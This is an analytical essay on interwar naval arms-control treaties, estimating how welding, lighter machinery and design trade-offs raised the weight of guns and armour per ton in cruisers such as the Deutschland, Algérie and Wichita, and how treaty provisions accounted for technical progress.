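A Kent-class cruiser is a fair comparison because Britain designed the class to the same nominal tonnage a few years earlier. The displacement given below is Lillicrap's estimate. The range at 20 knots is calculated by the method used earlier for the Deutschland, assuming the ship burned 0.8 to 1.0 lb of oil per horsepower-hour.

| | Deutschland | Kent class |
|---|---|---|
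| Standard displacement (long tons) | 10,600 | About 9,900 |
| Main guns | Six 11-inch | Eight 8-inch |
| Weight of one broadside (kg) | 1,980 | 930 |
| Side armour (mm) | 80 | 25 |
| Design speed (knots) | 26 | 31.5 |
| Fuel (long tons) | 2,710 | 3,200 |
| Range at 20 knots (nautical miles) | 10,000 | About 6,500 to 8,000 |

The German broadside consists of six 300 kg shells and four 45 kg shells, or 1,980 kg in total. Navypedia gives 2,164 kg, but that seems to include all eight 15 cm guns, only four of which could fire on the same side. Even the lower figure is more than twice the weight of a Kent's broadside, although the Kent's 8-inch guns fired faster, which narrowed the gap over several minutes of fighting.

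Other navies' early treaty cruisers were no better protected than the Kents. Weapons and Warfare describes the French Duquesne and Tourville as virtually unprotected and the later Suffren as having a narrow 50 mm belt over her machinery.

The table makes the German ship look better than she was. According to Weapons and Warfare, the navy found in tests that vibration from the diesels made the rangefinders unusable over a range of speeds, and elsewhere was sometimes so strong that the crew could not get an image through their instruments. Her builders had saved weight even on the engine foundations, and soon after she entered service the foundations and some welded seams burst. The crew had to limit engine speed to contain the damage. Later work reduced the vibration to a tolerable level, and in the Admiral Scheer a separate suspension for the armoured foretop cut it by 90 per cent.

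On a long voyage in the spring of 1935, the ship covered 12,286 nautical miles in almost exactly 32 days, an average of 16 knots, and her captain reported that the engines had proved themselves in every respect. According to Weapons and Warfare, such reports tended to play down weaknesses. By February 1938 she had sailed more than 130,000 miles, and her engine mountings had cracked again.

Opinions differed on the fighting value of such a ship. In January 1930 Sir Herbert Russell wrote in the Naval and Military Record that he thought the type was the battleship of the future. A March 1931 report in Papers Past put the ship's cost at £4,000,000 and said that it could escape any capital ship except a battlecruiser and overpower anything weaker than a dreadnought, the standard type of battleship since 1906.

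The American engineer was less impressed. He expected the German ship to cost two or three times as much as a light cruiser built in Germany, and asked whether Britain or the United States would rather have one of her or two ordinary 10,000-ton cruisers. Both countries already had battleships with far heavier guns, some of them nearly as fast. He advised their navies to copy the welding, the light alloys and perhaps a diesel for cruising, but not the ship itself. Germany, however, could build nothing larger, and he thought she was apparently the most powerful ship possible on that tonnage, whatever the expense.

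The tonnage limit gave Germany a reason to pay for weight savings that a navy free to build larger ships would not have thought worthwhile. The Deutschland class is therefore a poor guide to how powerful a 10,000-ton warship would normally be.

### Germany's offer and the French answer

Once the Allies learned the details of the design, they tried to stop the ship from being built. The German navy offered to halt work on the first ship if Germany could join the Washington treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships, about 24 per cent of Britain's 525,000. Joining would in effect have ended the naval limits of Versailles. Britain and the United States were inclined to make concessions, but France refused any change to the treaty. The ship broke no rule at its declared displacement, so the Allies had no legal way to prevent it after the talks failed.

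The argument continued at the London naval conference of 1930. In Berlin, according to Papers Past's *Germany's Warships*, the Socialist newspaper Vorwärts complained that the new ship had given French nationalists a reason to oppose disarmament. German nationalists wanted six such ships to protect the coast against Russia and Poland. Papers Past's *German Self-Assertion* reports that German naval circles called the French alarm hypocrisy, and that the Foreign Office described raising the subject in London as a "poisoned bullet". The naval circles also predicted that France would build four 15,000-ton "super-cruisers".

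In December 1932 France laid down the much larger Dunkerque, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons with eight 13-inch guns and a speed of about 30 knots. A sister ship, the Strasbourg, followed. Each could catch and outgun a Panzerschiff. Germany in turn redesigned its fourth and fifth Panzerschiffe as the battlecruisers Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, with steam turbines and more than three times the declared tonnage of the Deutschland.

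In June 1935 Britain signed a separate agreement that allowed Germany a fleet of 35 per cent of British tonnage, a larger share than the 24 per cent of capital ships that Germany had asked for earlier. For Britain, this replaced the naval clauses of Versailles, seven months before the German navy commissioned the Graf Spee. The 10,000-ton limit no longer mattered between the two countries, but understating a ship's tonnage still did, because Germany's quota was in tons. By declaring the three Panzerschiffe at 30,000 tons in total, Germany left almost 4,500 tons out of the count.

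## How fast fighting power per ton rose

Better engineering probably raised the weight of guns and armour that a warship could carry per ton by 1 to 4 per cent a year from the early 1920s to the late 1930s. Some ships improved several times faster, but only because their navies also gave up speed, used tonnage that earlier ships had left unused, or counted part of the hull as armour. Two estimates support this range. One adds up the savings on hull and machinery, and the other compares ships of the same type built some years apart.

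### Adding up the savings

Suppose the hull takes 40 per cent of a ship's displacement, the machinery 20 per cent, and payload and equipment the remaining 40. If the hull becomes 15 per cent lighter and the machinery 25 per cent lighter, they free 6 and 5 per cent of the displacement. The payload then rises from 40 per cent to 51, a gain of 27.5 per cent. If this takes 15 years, the annual rate *g* satisfies

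(1 + *g*)¹⁵ = 1.275,

which gives about 1.6 per cent a year.

Lillicrap's estimate for the Kent class gives more realistic shares for a cruiser than the round numbers above, and the savings can be taken from trials and records of the period. Welding saved about 500 tons in the Ark Royal, or roughly 5 to 7 per cent of her structure. The earlier estimate for Lillicrap's cruiser, with welding and high-tensile steel combined, was 730 tons, or 14 per cent of the hull. The hull saving therefore lies somewhere between 5 and 14 per cent.

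Kingcome's figures for machinery weight cover periods longer than 15 years, so the reductions need scaling down to a 15-year equivalent. Between the D class cruisers of about 1918 and a modern cruiser of 1949, machinery weight per horsepower fell by 36 per cent, equivalent to 20 per cent in 15 years. In the battleship Queen Elizabeth, it fell by 49 per cent between 1912 and 1940, equivalent to 30 per cent in 15 years.

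| | Round numbers | Lillicrap's cruiser, low | Lillicrap's cruiser, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on hull | 15% | 5% | 14% |
| Saving on machinery | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Payload share before | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| Payload share after | 51% | 25% | 32% |
| Rise in payload | 27.5% | 38% | 75% |
| Rise per year over 15 years | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

The cruiser gains more than the ship with round numbers, mostly because she started with so little payload. In the low case, the extra 685 tons adds more than a third to her 1,820 tons of guns and armour. Counting her 675 tons of equipment as payload, as the round numbers do, lowers her gain to between 1.6 and 3 per cent a year. All these figures assume that the navy used every saved ton for guns or armour.

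### Ships built years apart

Comparing finished ships avoids guessing how much weight each method saved, but the comparison also reflects everything else that changed between the two designs.

| Ship | Laid down | Standard displacement (tons) | Armour | Main guns | Horsepower | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duquesne (France) | 1924 | 10,000 | 430 tons | Eight 8-inch | 120,000 | 33.7 |
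| Suffren (France) | 1926 | 10,000 | 951 tons | Eight 8-inch | 90,000 | 32 |
| Algérie (France) | 1931 | 10,109 | 2,657 tons | Eight 8-inch | 84,000 | 31 |
| Pensacola (US) | 1926 | 9,097 | Belt 2.5–4 inches, deck 1–1.75 | Ten 8-inch | 107,000 | 32.5 |
| Wichita (US) | 1935 | 10,589 | Belt 4–6.4 inches, deck 2.25 | Nine 8-inch | 100,000 | 33 |
| American wartime destroyer | About 1918 | 1,200 | None | Four 4-inch | About 27,000 | 35 |
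| American treaty destroyer | About 1934 | 1,500 | None | Four or five 5-inch | About 49,000 | 37.5 |

### From the Duquesne to the Algérie

The Duquesne and her sister were France's first cruisers built to the Washington limit. According to Navypedia's *DUQUESNE heavy cruisers (1928)*, the navy wanted them for long-range scouting and work on the colonial trade routes. They needed to outrun British and American light cruisers and outgun armed merchant ships, so the designers did not regard thin armour as a serious weakness.

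The navy changed its mind when it learned that Italy's new Trento class had a 70 mm belt. In the next class it gave up about 2 knots and a quarter of the engine power, and used the weight saved for armour. According to Navypedia, protection rose from 430 tons to 951 in the Suffren, 1,374 in the Colbert and Foch, and 1,533 in the Dupleix. The Suffren and the Colbert also had two coal-burning boilers, and their bunkers, which were 2 metres wide and held about 500 tons of coal, shielded part of the machinery. Because the coal was fuel, it did not count towards standard displacement.

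The Algérie, designed to match Italy's Zara class, raised protection to 2,657 tons. Navypedia describes her as practically the first heavy cruiser anywhere with adequate protection for her guns and ammunition. If the Duquesne and the Algérie each carried 1,000 tons of armament, as Lillicrap's cruiser did, the combined weight of armament and protection rose from 1,430 tons to 3,657 in under six and a half years. That is about 16 per cent a year, four times the highest rate that the component savings can support.

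Part of the difference came from lower speed. The Algérie had 36,000 horsepower less than the Duquesne. At 34 to 46 lb per horsepower, the American and British figures for cruisers of the late 1920s, the reduction saved between 540 and 730 tons.

Some of that reduction in power may have come from a better hull shape. If power rises with the cube of speed, the Duquesne would have needed about 93,000 horsepower for 31 knots, while the Algérie needed only 84,000. But the Duquesne could reportedly make 30 knots on half her power, which implies that the power needed rises much more steeply at high speed. In that case, the lower speed explains the whole reduction. The lower speed therefore saved 400 to 730 tons, equal to between a fifth and a third of the Algérie's extra armour.

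The other savings can only be estimated. The estimates in the table are based on the assumptions that French machinery became lighter at the British rate and that welding saved 5 to 10 per cent of a 5,300-ton hull.

| Possible source of the extra 2,227 tons | Tons |
|---|---|
| Lower engine power | 540–730 |
| Lighter machinery for the same power | 160–250 |
| Welding | 270–530 |
| Exceeding the limit by 109 tons | About 50 |
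| Unexplained | About 700–1,200 |

The unexplained part is too large to be explained by error in the other rows. Most likely, some of the Algérie's armour also served as part of her hull structure, as the Yubari's had. Her armoured deck joined two long vertical bulkheads that ran between the end turrets, forming a box along the middle of the ship.

The bulkheads were probably also counted under protection instead of hull. They were 40 mm thick, while the Duquesne's were 12 to 14 mm. If the protected part of the ship was 110 metres long and the bulkheads were 6 metres high, they weighed about 400 tons. On the same assumptions, the belt weighed about 700 tons and the deck 950. The total of 2,657 tons is therefore believable, but it probably includes more parts of the ship than the 430 tons listed for the Duquesne. Other published figures for the earlier ships are lower still, such as 670 tons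 for the Suffren, which also suggests that the headings varied.

Turret weight adds another complication. According to NavWeaps, each twin turret weighed 177 tons on the Duquesne and about 220 tons on the Algérie, so the Algérie's four turrets weighed roughly 170 tons more in total, with the same number of guns. Much of the extra weight was thicker armour, and a designer who listed the whole turret under armament and its plates under protection would count the plates twice.

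### From the Pensacola to the Wichita

American designers also started by giving up armour. In November 1923 they drew a 34-knot cruiser with twelve 8-inch guns and no armour except light plating on the conning tower. Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A" ... November 16, 1923* notes that even this ship proved too heavy and too costly. The navy settled on ten guns and some armour for the Pensacola class.

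The finished ship weighed less than expected. History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers* gives her standard displacement as 9,097 tons, about 900 tons below the 10,000-ton limit. *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, an American newspaper report from the 1930s, put each of the first eight 8-inch cruisers about 1,000 tons below it. Designers had allowed too large a margin for fear of exceeding the limit, and the navy paid bonuses to builders who saved weight. The builders made extensive use of welding, aluminium and other light metals. As a result, the eight ships were thinly armoured, and the navy could no longer use the spare tonnage, some 8,000 tons in all, to improve them.

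The last ten ships could use this tonnage from the start. According to the same report, some officers wanted to give up speed for an even thicker deck, but the high command preferred to keep the speed. Little of the American improvement therefore came from making ships slower.

The Wichita, the last of the eighteen, exceeded the limit, with a standard displacement usually given as 10,589 tons. The navy completed her with only six of her eight 5-inch guns to keep her weight down. When it added the other two, she became top-heavy, and it had to put 200 tons of pig iron in her bottom.

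Her armour weight has to be estimated from the armour's thickness. A protected length of 330 feet, a belt 13 feet high and a deck 60 feet wide are reasonable guesses for a ship of this size. With those dimensions, each inch of belt thickness on both sides weighs about 156 tons, and each inch of deck about 360. If the belt was on average 2.5 inches thicker than the Pensacola's and the deck 1 inch thicker, the extra armour weighed about 750 tons. Thicker turrets and barbettes (the armoured tubes beneath the turrets) may have added another 300 to 400 tons.

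The Wichita displaced almost 1,500 tons more than the Pensacola. If half of that went into extra hull, the other 750 tons could go to payload. About 450 tons of this came from the treaty allowance that the Pensacola had left unused, and 300 from the Wichita exceeding the treaty limit. Slightly lower engine power saved another 100 tons. Better engineering would then account for only 200 to 300 tons of the extra armour.

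On a payload of 1,820 tons, this is a gain of 11 to 16 per cent in nine years, or 1.2 to 1.7 per cent a year. The estimate is rough and ignores the exchange of one 8-inch gun for four more 5-inch guns. But it shows that the treaty figure of 10,000 tons would be a misleading basis for comparing the two ships.

### American destroyers

A 1938 U.S. Naval Institute prize essay compares a wartime destroyer of 1,200 tons with a modern one of 1,500 tons, the London treaty's limit for most destroyers. The older ship predates the treaties, so the fair comparison is per ton.

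A 4-inch shell weighed about 33 lb and a 5-inch shell about 55 lb. The wartime ship fired 132 lb of shell with one round from each main gun, or 0.11 lb per ton of displacement. The newer ship fired 220 to 275 lb, or 0.15 to 0.18 lb per ton. The weight of shell per ton therefore rose 33 to 67 per cent in about 16 years, or 1.8 to 3.2 per cent a year.

The newer destroyers gained these guns and were also 2.5 knots faster, with engines that gave 45 per cent more power per ton. Their 49,000-horsepower machinery would have weighed 766 tons, half the ship, at the 35 lb per horsepower of a British destroyer leader of about 1928. Machinery must have become considerably lighter, so a count of shells per ton understates the improvement.

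The count also overstates the wartime ships' firepower, because two of their four guns were amidships on opposite sides and only three could fire at the same target. Later designers put the guns on the centreline, where all of them could. Like the Yubari's better layout, this improved the ship without making anything lighter.

### A likely range

| Comparison | Period | Gain per year | What the gain includes |
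|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and machinery savings in a cruiser | 15 years | 2.2–3.8% | All savings spent on payload |
| The same, counting equipment as payload | 15 years | 1.6–3.0% | As above |
| Duquesne to Algérie | 6.4 years | About 16% | Also lower speed and changed headings |
| Pensacola to Wichita | 9 years | 1.2–1.7% | Only what tonnage and power do not explain |
| American destroyers | About 16 years | 1.8–3.2% | Shell weight only; speed also rose |

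Without the French pair, the figures range from about 1 to 4 per cent a year, and 2 to 3 per cent fits most of them. Payload per ton would double in 35 years at 2 per cent a year and in 23 years at 3 per cent, both longer than the treaties lasted.

These estimates are not fully independent. The American cruiser comparison takes its payload from Lillicrap, and its armour weights are based on guessed dimensions. The destroyer estimates measure something different from the cruiser estimates. The similar size of the results is reassuring, but it does not settle whether the true rate was 2 or 3 per cent.

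### What the weight of guns and armour leaves out

A deck adds little to a ship's safety if every shell goes through it, but a somewhat thicker one may keep out most of them. Navypedia credits the Algérie with immunity between 18,000 and 26,000 metres, apparently against the 8-inch guns of Germany's later Admiral Hipper class. The Duquesne's 30 mm plates would have given her no comparable immune zone, so at those ranges the Algérie's advantage was much greater than a comparison of the weights would indicate.

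Steelmakers also improved armor plate. An 8-inch gun had to be within 10,000 yards to pierce the Wichita's face-hardened belt, compared with 16,400 yards for the belts of earlier American cruisers. Part of this gain came from thicker armor and part from better steel, which added no weight.

Navies could reduce a ship's reported weight by carrying fewer shells. NavWeaps notes that the Suffren class, and probably the other French heavy cruisers, carried 120 rounds per gun in peacetime but had room for 150. The missing 240 rounds would have weighed about 45 tons with their charges. That is a small part of a 10,000-ton ship's weight, but in a long battle a fifth less ammunition would matter more than 45 tons of armour.

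Fire control, the instruments and calculating machines that aim the guns, weighed little and could make all the guns more effective. The Algérie was the first large French ship to carry its fire control on a tower mast. But the 1938 essayist, comparing the bridge of a wartime destroyer with the "maze of gadgets" on the new Winslow, doubted that such equipment would keep working in the confusion of battle.

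Aircraft let a cruiser search far beyond the horizon, but their catapults, cranes and fuel took up weight and deck space without adding to her guns or armour. Radar came too late to affect the treaty designs. The Algérie received her first set in April 1942, eight years after she entered service, which made her more capable with hardly any other change.

Some of the weight savings made ships less comfortable for their crews. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* states that under a fixed limit, the weight for more armour or armament had to come from the machinery or the "habitability" of the ship. Crowded quarters wear men down on a long voyage, but this effect does not appear in a list of weights.

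Durability is the hardest of these to judge. The same Admiralty paper argues that nobody can measure reliability directly and only long experience reveals it. A ship can therefore look like a success for years before her lighter parts begin to fail. During the Second World War, the welded hulls of American-built escort carriers cracked in the Arctic cold. Brown records that the Royal Navy preferred its own riveted carriers for the Murmansk convoys, although they were inferior in operation.

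Counting guns alone can make progress look like decline. The essayist pointed out that an old American cruiser, the Detroit, had carried ten 5-inch guns on 2,089 tons, while a later Detroit carried ten 6-inch guns on 7,050 tons. The battleship Indiana of the 1890s had four 13-inch and eight 8-inch guns on 10,288 tons, a heavier armament than the Deutschland's on about the same displacement. But the Deutschland made at least 26 knots, compared with the Indiana's 16. By the cube rule, a ship of the same size needs more than four times the power to go that much faster, and the machinery to produce that power takes up weight that could have gone into guns.

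### Absolute and relative erosion

Tonnage can become a less reliable measure of fighting power in two ways. The loss is absolute when ships improve over time, as a 10,000-ton ship built in 1936 had more fighting power than one built in 1922. At 2 to 3 per cent a year, the gain over those 14 years is 32 to 51 per cent. The loss is relative when one navy may get more fighting power from 10,000 tons than another does in the same year. Only the relative loss distorts a comparison between two fleets of similar age.

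If both navies adopt every method at the same time, neither falls behind the other, however fast they improve. If one is *L* years ahead and fighting power per ton grows by a fraction *g* each year, its newest ships are stronger per ton by a factor of (1 + *g*)ᴸ. With a five-year lead and a 3 per cent annual gain, the advantage is 16 per cent. It would be 5 per cent with a 1 per cent annual gain and 22 per cent with a 4 per cent gain.

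There is good evidence that rivals kept up with one another. France redesigned its cruisers within about a year of learning what Italy was building, and the French cruiser Algérie in turn influenced the Admiral Hipper class. Several navies were also welding large parts of their warships by the mid-1930s. Tonnage would so have remained a fair guide to the relative strength of new ships, even though fighting power per ton had risen.

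Welding is the main evidence for a real early lead. Germany welded most of the Deutschland's hull about six years before Britain built the Seagull. This probably saved 400 to 800 tons. In a Kent-class cruiser, that saving would have raised the weight of guns and armour by 22 to 44 per cent, enough to matter in a fight between two ships.

The rise in fighting power per ton mattered less for whole fleets. A navy that replaces a twentieth of its ships each year has renewed only a quarter of them after five years. If the new ships are 16 per cent stronger per ton, the fleet is only 4 per cent stronger per ton. Germany built only three Panzerschiffe before it moved on to larger ships. Rivals also learned from the mistakes of early adopters, and Japan lost much of its lead when it had to take the Mogami apart.

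Differences in ships' ages distorted the comparison more seriously. The Duquesne and the Algérie counted almost equally against a tonnage limit, as did the first and last American heavy cruisers. If payload per ton rises by 3 per cent a year, a fleet whose ships are on average ten years newer than its rival's can carry 34 per cent more payload on the same tonnage. That is more than twice the advantage of a five-year technical lead. Tonnage was therefore a reasonable measure for comparing two new cruisers, but a poor one for comparing a new fleet with an old one.

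### Why the savings could not continue

A ship's payload can never exceed its displacement. If the hull, machinery and equipment of Lillicrap's cruiser had weighed nothing, its 1,820 tons of guns and armour could have grown to 9,895 tons, or 5.4 times as much. A more realistic limit is about 4,640 tons, or 2.5 times the original, which assumes cutting the weight of the hull by a third and that of the machinery by half. If payload grew by 3 per cent a year, designers would have reached that limit in just over 30 years.

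Each further saving also brought a smaller gain, so payload could grow more slowly even if engineers kept lightening hulls at a steady rate. Making a 5,300-ton hull 10 per cent lighter frees 530 tons, which adds 29 per cent to a payload of 1,820 tons. Another 10 per cent cut frees 477 tons and adds 20 per cent, and a third adds 15 per cent.

Buckling and rust limited how thin hull plates could be. Welding saved weight by eliminating the overlaps between riveted plates, so most of its saving could be made only once, although navies took many years to make it.

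Larger boilers saved weight, but *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* describes several limits on their size. An oil sprayer's flame had a maximum length, and designers of about 1928 were already close to it. The ship also needed enough room beside each boiler to pull out the superheater. A longer boiler room would let in more water if a shell or torpedo opened it to the sea. Taller boilers needed longer tubes, which overheated when the crew forced the fires.

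Some of these limits were temporary, but engineers had to solve each problem separately. Better oil sprayers later made larger boilers possible. The Admiralty engineers also suggested replacing the furnace's heavy brick walls with water-heating tubes, as power stations had done, but they worried about keeping the water moving when a warship suddenly changed speed.

Designers could not always use the weight they saved. Machinery sits low in a ship, and guns, turrets and deck armour sit high. Moving 500 tons from the engine rooms to the deck makes a ship less stable, and the navy may then have to widen her or add ballast. The Wichita carried 200 tons of pig iron as ballast, about as much weight as better engineering had saved on her. Guns also need deck space and clear arcs of fire, and a crew needs roughly the same food and sleeping space whatever the hull weighs.

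When the limits lapsed, the US Navy built larger cruisers. History of War's *New Orleans Class Cruisers* gives the wartime Baltimore class a standard displacement of 14,472 tons, nearly 50 per cent more than the treaty cruisers. The Baltimores had nine 8-inch guns, like the Wichita, and the Navy used the extra tonnage for other things, including more anti-aircraft guns.

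## How the naval treaties allowed for technical progress

Besides limiting tonnage, the naval treaties capped the calibre of guns, set minimum ages for replacing ships, required governments to report the particulars of new ones, and included terms for their own expiry or review. The Washington treaty also provided for a conference on "technical and scientific developments". But no provision automatically lowered the tonnage limits as engineering improved.

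### Gun calibre

The Washington treaty limited guns to 16 inches in capital ships and to 8 inches in carriers and all other new warships. Carriers could also have no more than ten guns above 6 inches, or eight if they exceeded 27,000 tons. According to Naval Gazing, this was to stop a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its calibre. The Deutschland's 11-inch shells weighed 300 kg and a Kent's 8-inch shells about 116 kg, a ratio of 2.6, which is also the cube of 11/8. The calibre limit therefore prevented cruiser designers from using saved weight for much heavier shells, as Germany could under Versailles. They could still use it for more 8-inch guns, since the treaty did not limit their number in cruisers, or for thicker armour, bigger engines or larger fuel tanks. The limit may even have made armour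 more attractive, because it capped the size of shell that a rival's new cruiser could fire.

The London treaty of 1930, whose text is on NavWeaps, divided cruisers into those with guns above 6.1 inches and those without, and set a separate tonnage limit for each group. It also let the United States give up any of its last three 8-inch cruisers, at 10,000 tons each, and build 15,166 tons of cruisers with smaller guns for each one. This made a ton of 8-inch cruiser worth about one and a half tons of cruiser with smaller guns. The rate came from a political bargain, so it is weak evidence of fighting value, but the negotiators evidently did not regard all cruiser tons as equal.

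The treaties set further conditions for small ships. A vessel of 600 to 2,000 tons was exempt from the limits only if it had no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no torpedo tubes and a designed speed of at most 20 knots.

Dividing ships by gun calibre created a new way to evade the rules. A reader commenting on the Naval Gazing article points out that Japan designed the Mogami class with 6-inch guns but with turret rings large enough for 8-inch ones. The navy fitted the larger guns once the treaties had lapsed.

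The 1936 treaty, also on NavWeaps, lowered the gun limit for capital ships to 14 inches, but only if all the Washington powers agreed to it by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit went back to 16 inches. Britain had already chosen its guns by then. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the 14-inch limit is why the first two King George V class battleships, laid down on 1 January 1937, had 14-inch guns.

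The same treaty barred its members until 1943 from building new cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, and limited other new cruisers to 8,000 tons. A country that felt threatened by another's cruisers could claim an exception. The treaty also barred capital ships of less than 17,500 tons, apart from a class of very small ones with heavy guns. No member could therefore build its own version of the Deutschland.

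### Replacement ages

| Type of ship | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 20 years, with few new ships before late 1931 | Almost no new ships until 1937 | 26 years |
| Aircraft carriers | 20 years, but any age for the earliest | As in 1922 | 20 years |
| Cruisers above 3,000 tons, laid down from 1920 | None | 20 years | 20 years |
| Newer destroyers | None | 16 years | 16 years |
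| Submarines | None | 13 years | 13 years |

A minimum age for replacing ships delays new technology without necessarily slowing its long-term progress. The rule also limited the advantage a rich navy could gain by replacing its ships early. If a navy replaces a twentieth of its ships each year, its fleet is on average about ten years old. Without the rule, a rich navy at its tonnage limit might have replaced every ship after five years, giving its fleet an average age of two and a half years. If payload per ton rises by 3 per cent a year, the younger fleet could carry about 25 per cent more guns and armour on the same tonnage.

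The replacement ages restrained only navies that had reached their limits on total tonnage. Before 1930, the treaties set neither a total tonnage nor a replacement age for cruisers. The 1936 treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage, so its replacement ages had little practical effect.

The treaties restricted battleships most strictly. No signatory could start a new one between 1922 and 1936, apart from two British ships and a few that France and Italy could build. Navies could apply new methods to existing battleships only by rebuilding them, for which the Washington treaty allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against aircraft and submarines. The treaty barred most changes to side armour and main guns but did not mention engines.

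That left room for argument. The United States at first thought the treaty prohibited raising the elevation of old guns to increase their range, but it later adopted Britain's view that this was legal. The text also does not settle whether a navy could use weight saved by new machinery to add protection beyond the 3,000-ton allowance. New machinery saved about 1,500 tons in the Queen Elizabeth, whose rebuilding ended after the treaty had lapsed. If the treaty permitted it, a saving of that size would have let a navy add 4,500 tons of protection.

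The drafters plainly expected carriers to change rapidly. They declared all carriers that existed or were under construction in November 1921 "experimental" and allowed a navy to replace them at any age, within its total tonnage limit for carriers.

Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, argues that the restriction on battleships also made the three largest navies spend more on carriers than they would have chosen to. The US Navy's General Board ranked battleship modernisation first among its requests and new carriers last. If Hoffman is right, the ban on new battleships changed how navies fought more than any saving in hull weight did.

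### Notice of new ships

The treaties required governments to report more about their ships over time, and to do it earlier.

| Treaty | Ships covered | When | Main particulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Capital ships and carriers | "Promptly" | Key dates, standard displacement, length, beam, draught |
| 1930 | Most smaller warships | Within a month of laying the keel, and again on completion | The same, and the calibre of the largest gun |
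| 1936 | All main types | At least four months before laying the keel, and again on completion | Also horsepower, speed, type of machinery and fuel, number of guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft |

Early notice gave rivals time to respond, because a large warship took several years to build. A government that learned of a powerful new design before work began could start building a ship to counter it well before the first ship was ready. Under the 1936 rules, a navy that made an important change to the reported particulars before laying the keel had to wait another four months, which slightly discouraged late improvements.

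None of the lists included armour, hull weight or building methods. A rival could learn that a ship had steam turbines of a certain power, but not what they weighed or whether the yard had welded the hull.

The reports were also hard to verify. Hoffman says Japan understated the displacement of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. A cruiser 600 feet long and 65 feet wide sinks about an inch for every 65 tons, so an extra 3,000 tons would make it float nearly 4 feet deeper. But a full load of oil in a Kent-class cruiser weighed 3,200 tons, so an observer who saw a foreign cruiser floating 4 feet too low could not tell whether it was over the limit or had just refuelled.

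The horsepower and speed in the 1936 reports also offered a weak check on declared tonnage. By the old rule of thumb, a ship 20 per cent heavier than declared needs about 13 per cent more power for the same speed. Differences in hull shape could easily hide that increase.

### Article XXI and the expiry dates

Under Article XXI of the Washington treaty, any party could request a conference if a change of circumstances materially affected its naval security. The article also required the United States to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider what changes to the treaty "technical and scientific developments" might make necessary.

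The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so this conference was due soon after August 1931, but it came early. In October 1929 the British government invited the other powers to London for the following January. In its note, printed in Papers Past's *Naval Reduction Conference*, it said the conference should also deal with the questions on technical developments in the second paragraph of Article XXI. The Spectator's *The Coming Naval Conference* (1929) also reported that the meeting would replace the planned sequel to Washington, which it dated to 1932.

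Article XXI required the powers to meet but not to change anything, and it gave no method for deciding whether to raise or lower a limit, or by how much. The 1930 treaty kept the 10,000-ton limit for the largest cruisers. With gains of 2 to 3 per cent a year, the delegates would have had to lower that limit to roughly 7,900 to 8,500 tons after eight years to keep the ships' payload constant.

The Washington treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and then continue indefinitely unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave that notice in 1934. The 1930 treaty had a fixed end date, and its Article 23 required a new conference in 1935, according to the text printed in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. The 1936 treaty was to run only until the end of 1942.

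Shorter treaties left less time for a limit to become outdated. If payload per ton grew by 2 to 3 per cent a year, it would rise by 29 to 47 per cent during the 13 years of the Washington treaty, but by only 13 to 19 per cent in six years, the approximate length of each London treaty. The risk of a fixed end date was that any power that disliked the limits could refuse to renew them.

### The reasons governments gave for changing the limits

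None of the treaty texts or invitations gives weight-saving methods as a reason for changing a limit. The 1929 note referred to Article XXI, but its stated reasons were political and financial. Britain and the United States wanted equal strength in every category of ship, fewer replacement battleships and, if possible, the abolition of submarines. The preambles to the two London treaties refer to the dangers and burdens of naval competition.

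The papers for the 1935 conference are similar. In an invitation printed by the U.S. Department of State, the British Foreign Secretary, Samuel Hoare, relied on the expiry articles of the two earlier treaties. *Powers' Navies* (Papers Past) reported that the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons the conference aimed to agree on as many aspects of naval limitation as possible. *Naval Limitation* (Papers Past) reported that well-informed observers hoped the powers might at least limit individual ships if they could not agree on fleet totals. That is roughly what happened, and it explains the new form of the 1936 treaty better than engineering does.

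Article 28 of the 1936 treaty comes closest to mentioning technical progress. Under it, the powers were to consider, before the next conference, whether experience in designing and building capital ships would allow smaller ships or guns. The stated aim was to make capital ships cheaper. The war prevented the conference planned for 1941.

The changes to the tonnage limits do not look like a correction for better engineering, which would have lowered the limits steadily. The limits for new carriers and cruisers fell in 1936, but the limit for capital ships stayed the same and then rose by 10,000 tons in 1938. Naval advisers may well have discussed welding or lighter engines in committee, even if the formal treaty texts and diplomatic notes do not mention them.

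### Whether the limits drove innovation

Some people at the time believed the limits made ships more efficient. The American who wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in about 1928 said the limits required more skill than before, and urged designers to use every modern method of saving weight. He wanted Congress to pay for new ships, so he had a reason to stress how much there was to learn from building them. But Kingcome, the former British engineer-in-chief, also blamed the Washington treaty for how far his department went to save weight, and London newspapers said the Ark Royal was extensively welded because of the treaties.

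Germany's example also supports the claim. Germany faced the tightest tonnage limit on armoured ships, and it welded most of the Deutschland's hull when Britain was welding almost no warship structure.

However, most of the methods did not originate with the treaties. The same American writer traced welding to bridges and buildings, and light alloys to airships. A British yard had launched an all-welded coaster in 1920, high-pressure steam came from power stations, and Japan approved the Yubari before the Washington treaty was signed.

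Navies also had reasons besides the treaties to save weight. Before 1930 no treaty limit had any practical effect on destroyers, yet the American writer said that in these ships "everything is cut to the limit", because a lighter destroyer is faster. The Dutch cruiser De Ruyter had an all-welded hull, although the Netherlands had not signed the Washington treaty.

The money saved could alone justify a good deal of effort to reduce weight. Britain expected to save £220,000 by building the York about 1,500 tons lighter than a Kent, or nearly £150 a ton. With a growth factor of 3 to 5.5, each ton taken off the hull would therefore save about £400 to £800. This estimate is probably too high, because the York also had two fewer 8-inch guns, and guns cost more per ton than hull plating. Even so, a navy free to build ships of any size would have wanted cheap ways of saving weight.

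The treaties therefore probably made the most difference to the use of expensive ways of saving weight, such as aluminium fittings and special steels. A navy could not add a ton to a ship already at the 10,000-ton limit, so it might pay far more than £800 to save one. Welding cost about the same per ton as riveting and would have spread without the treaties, though perhaps more slowly in cruisers.

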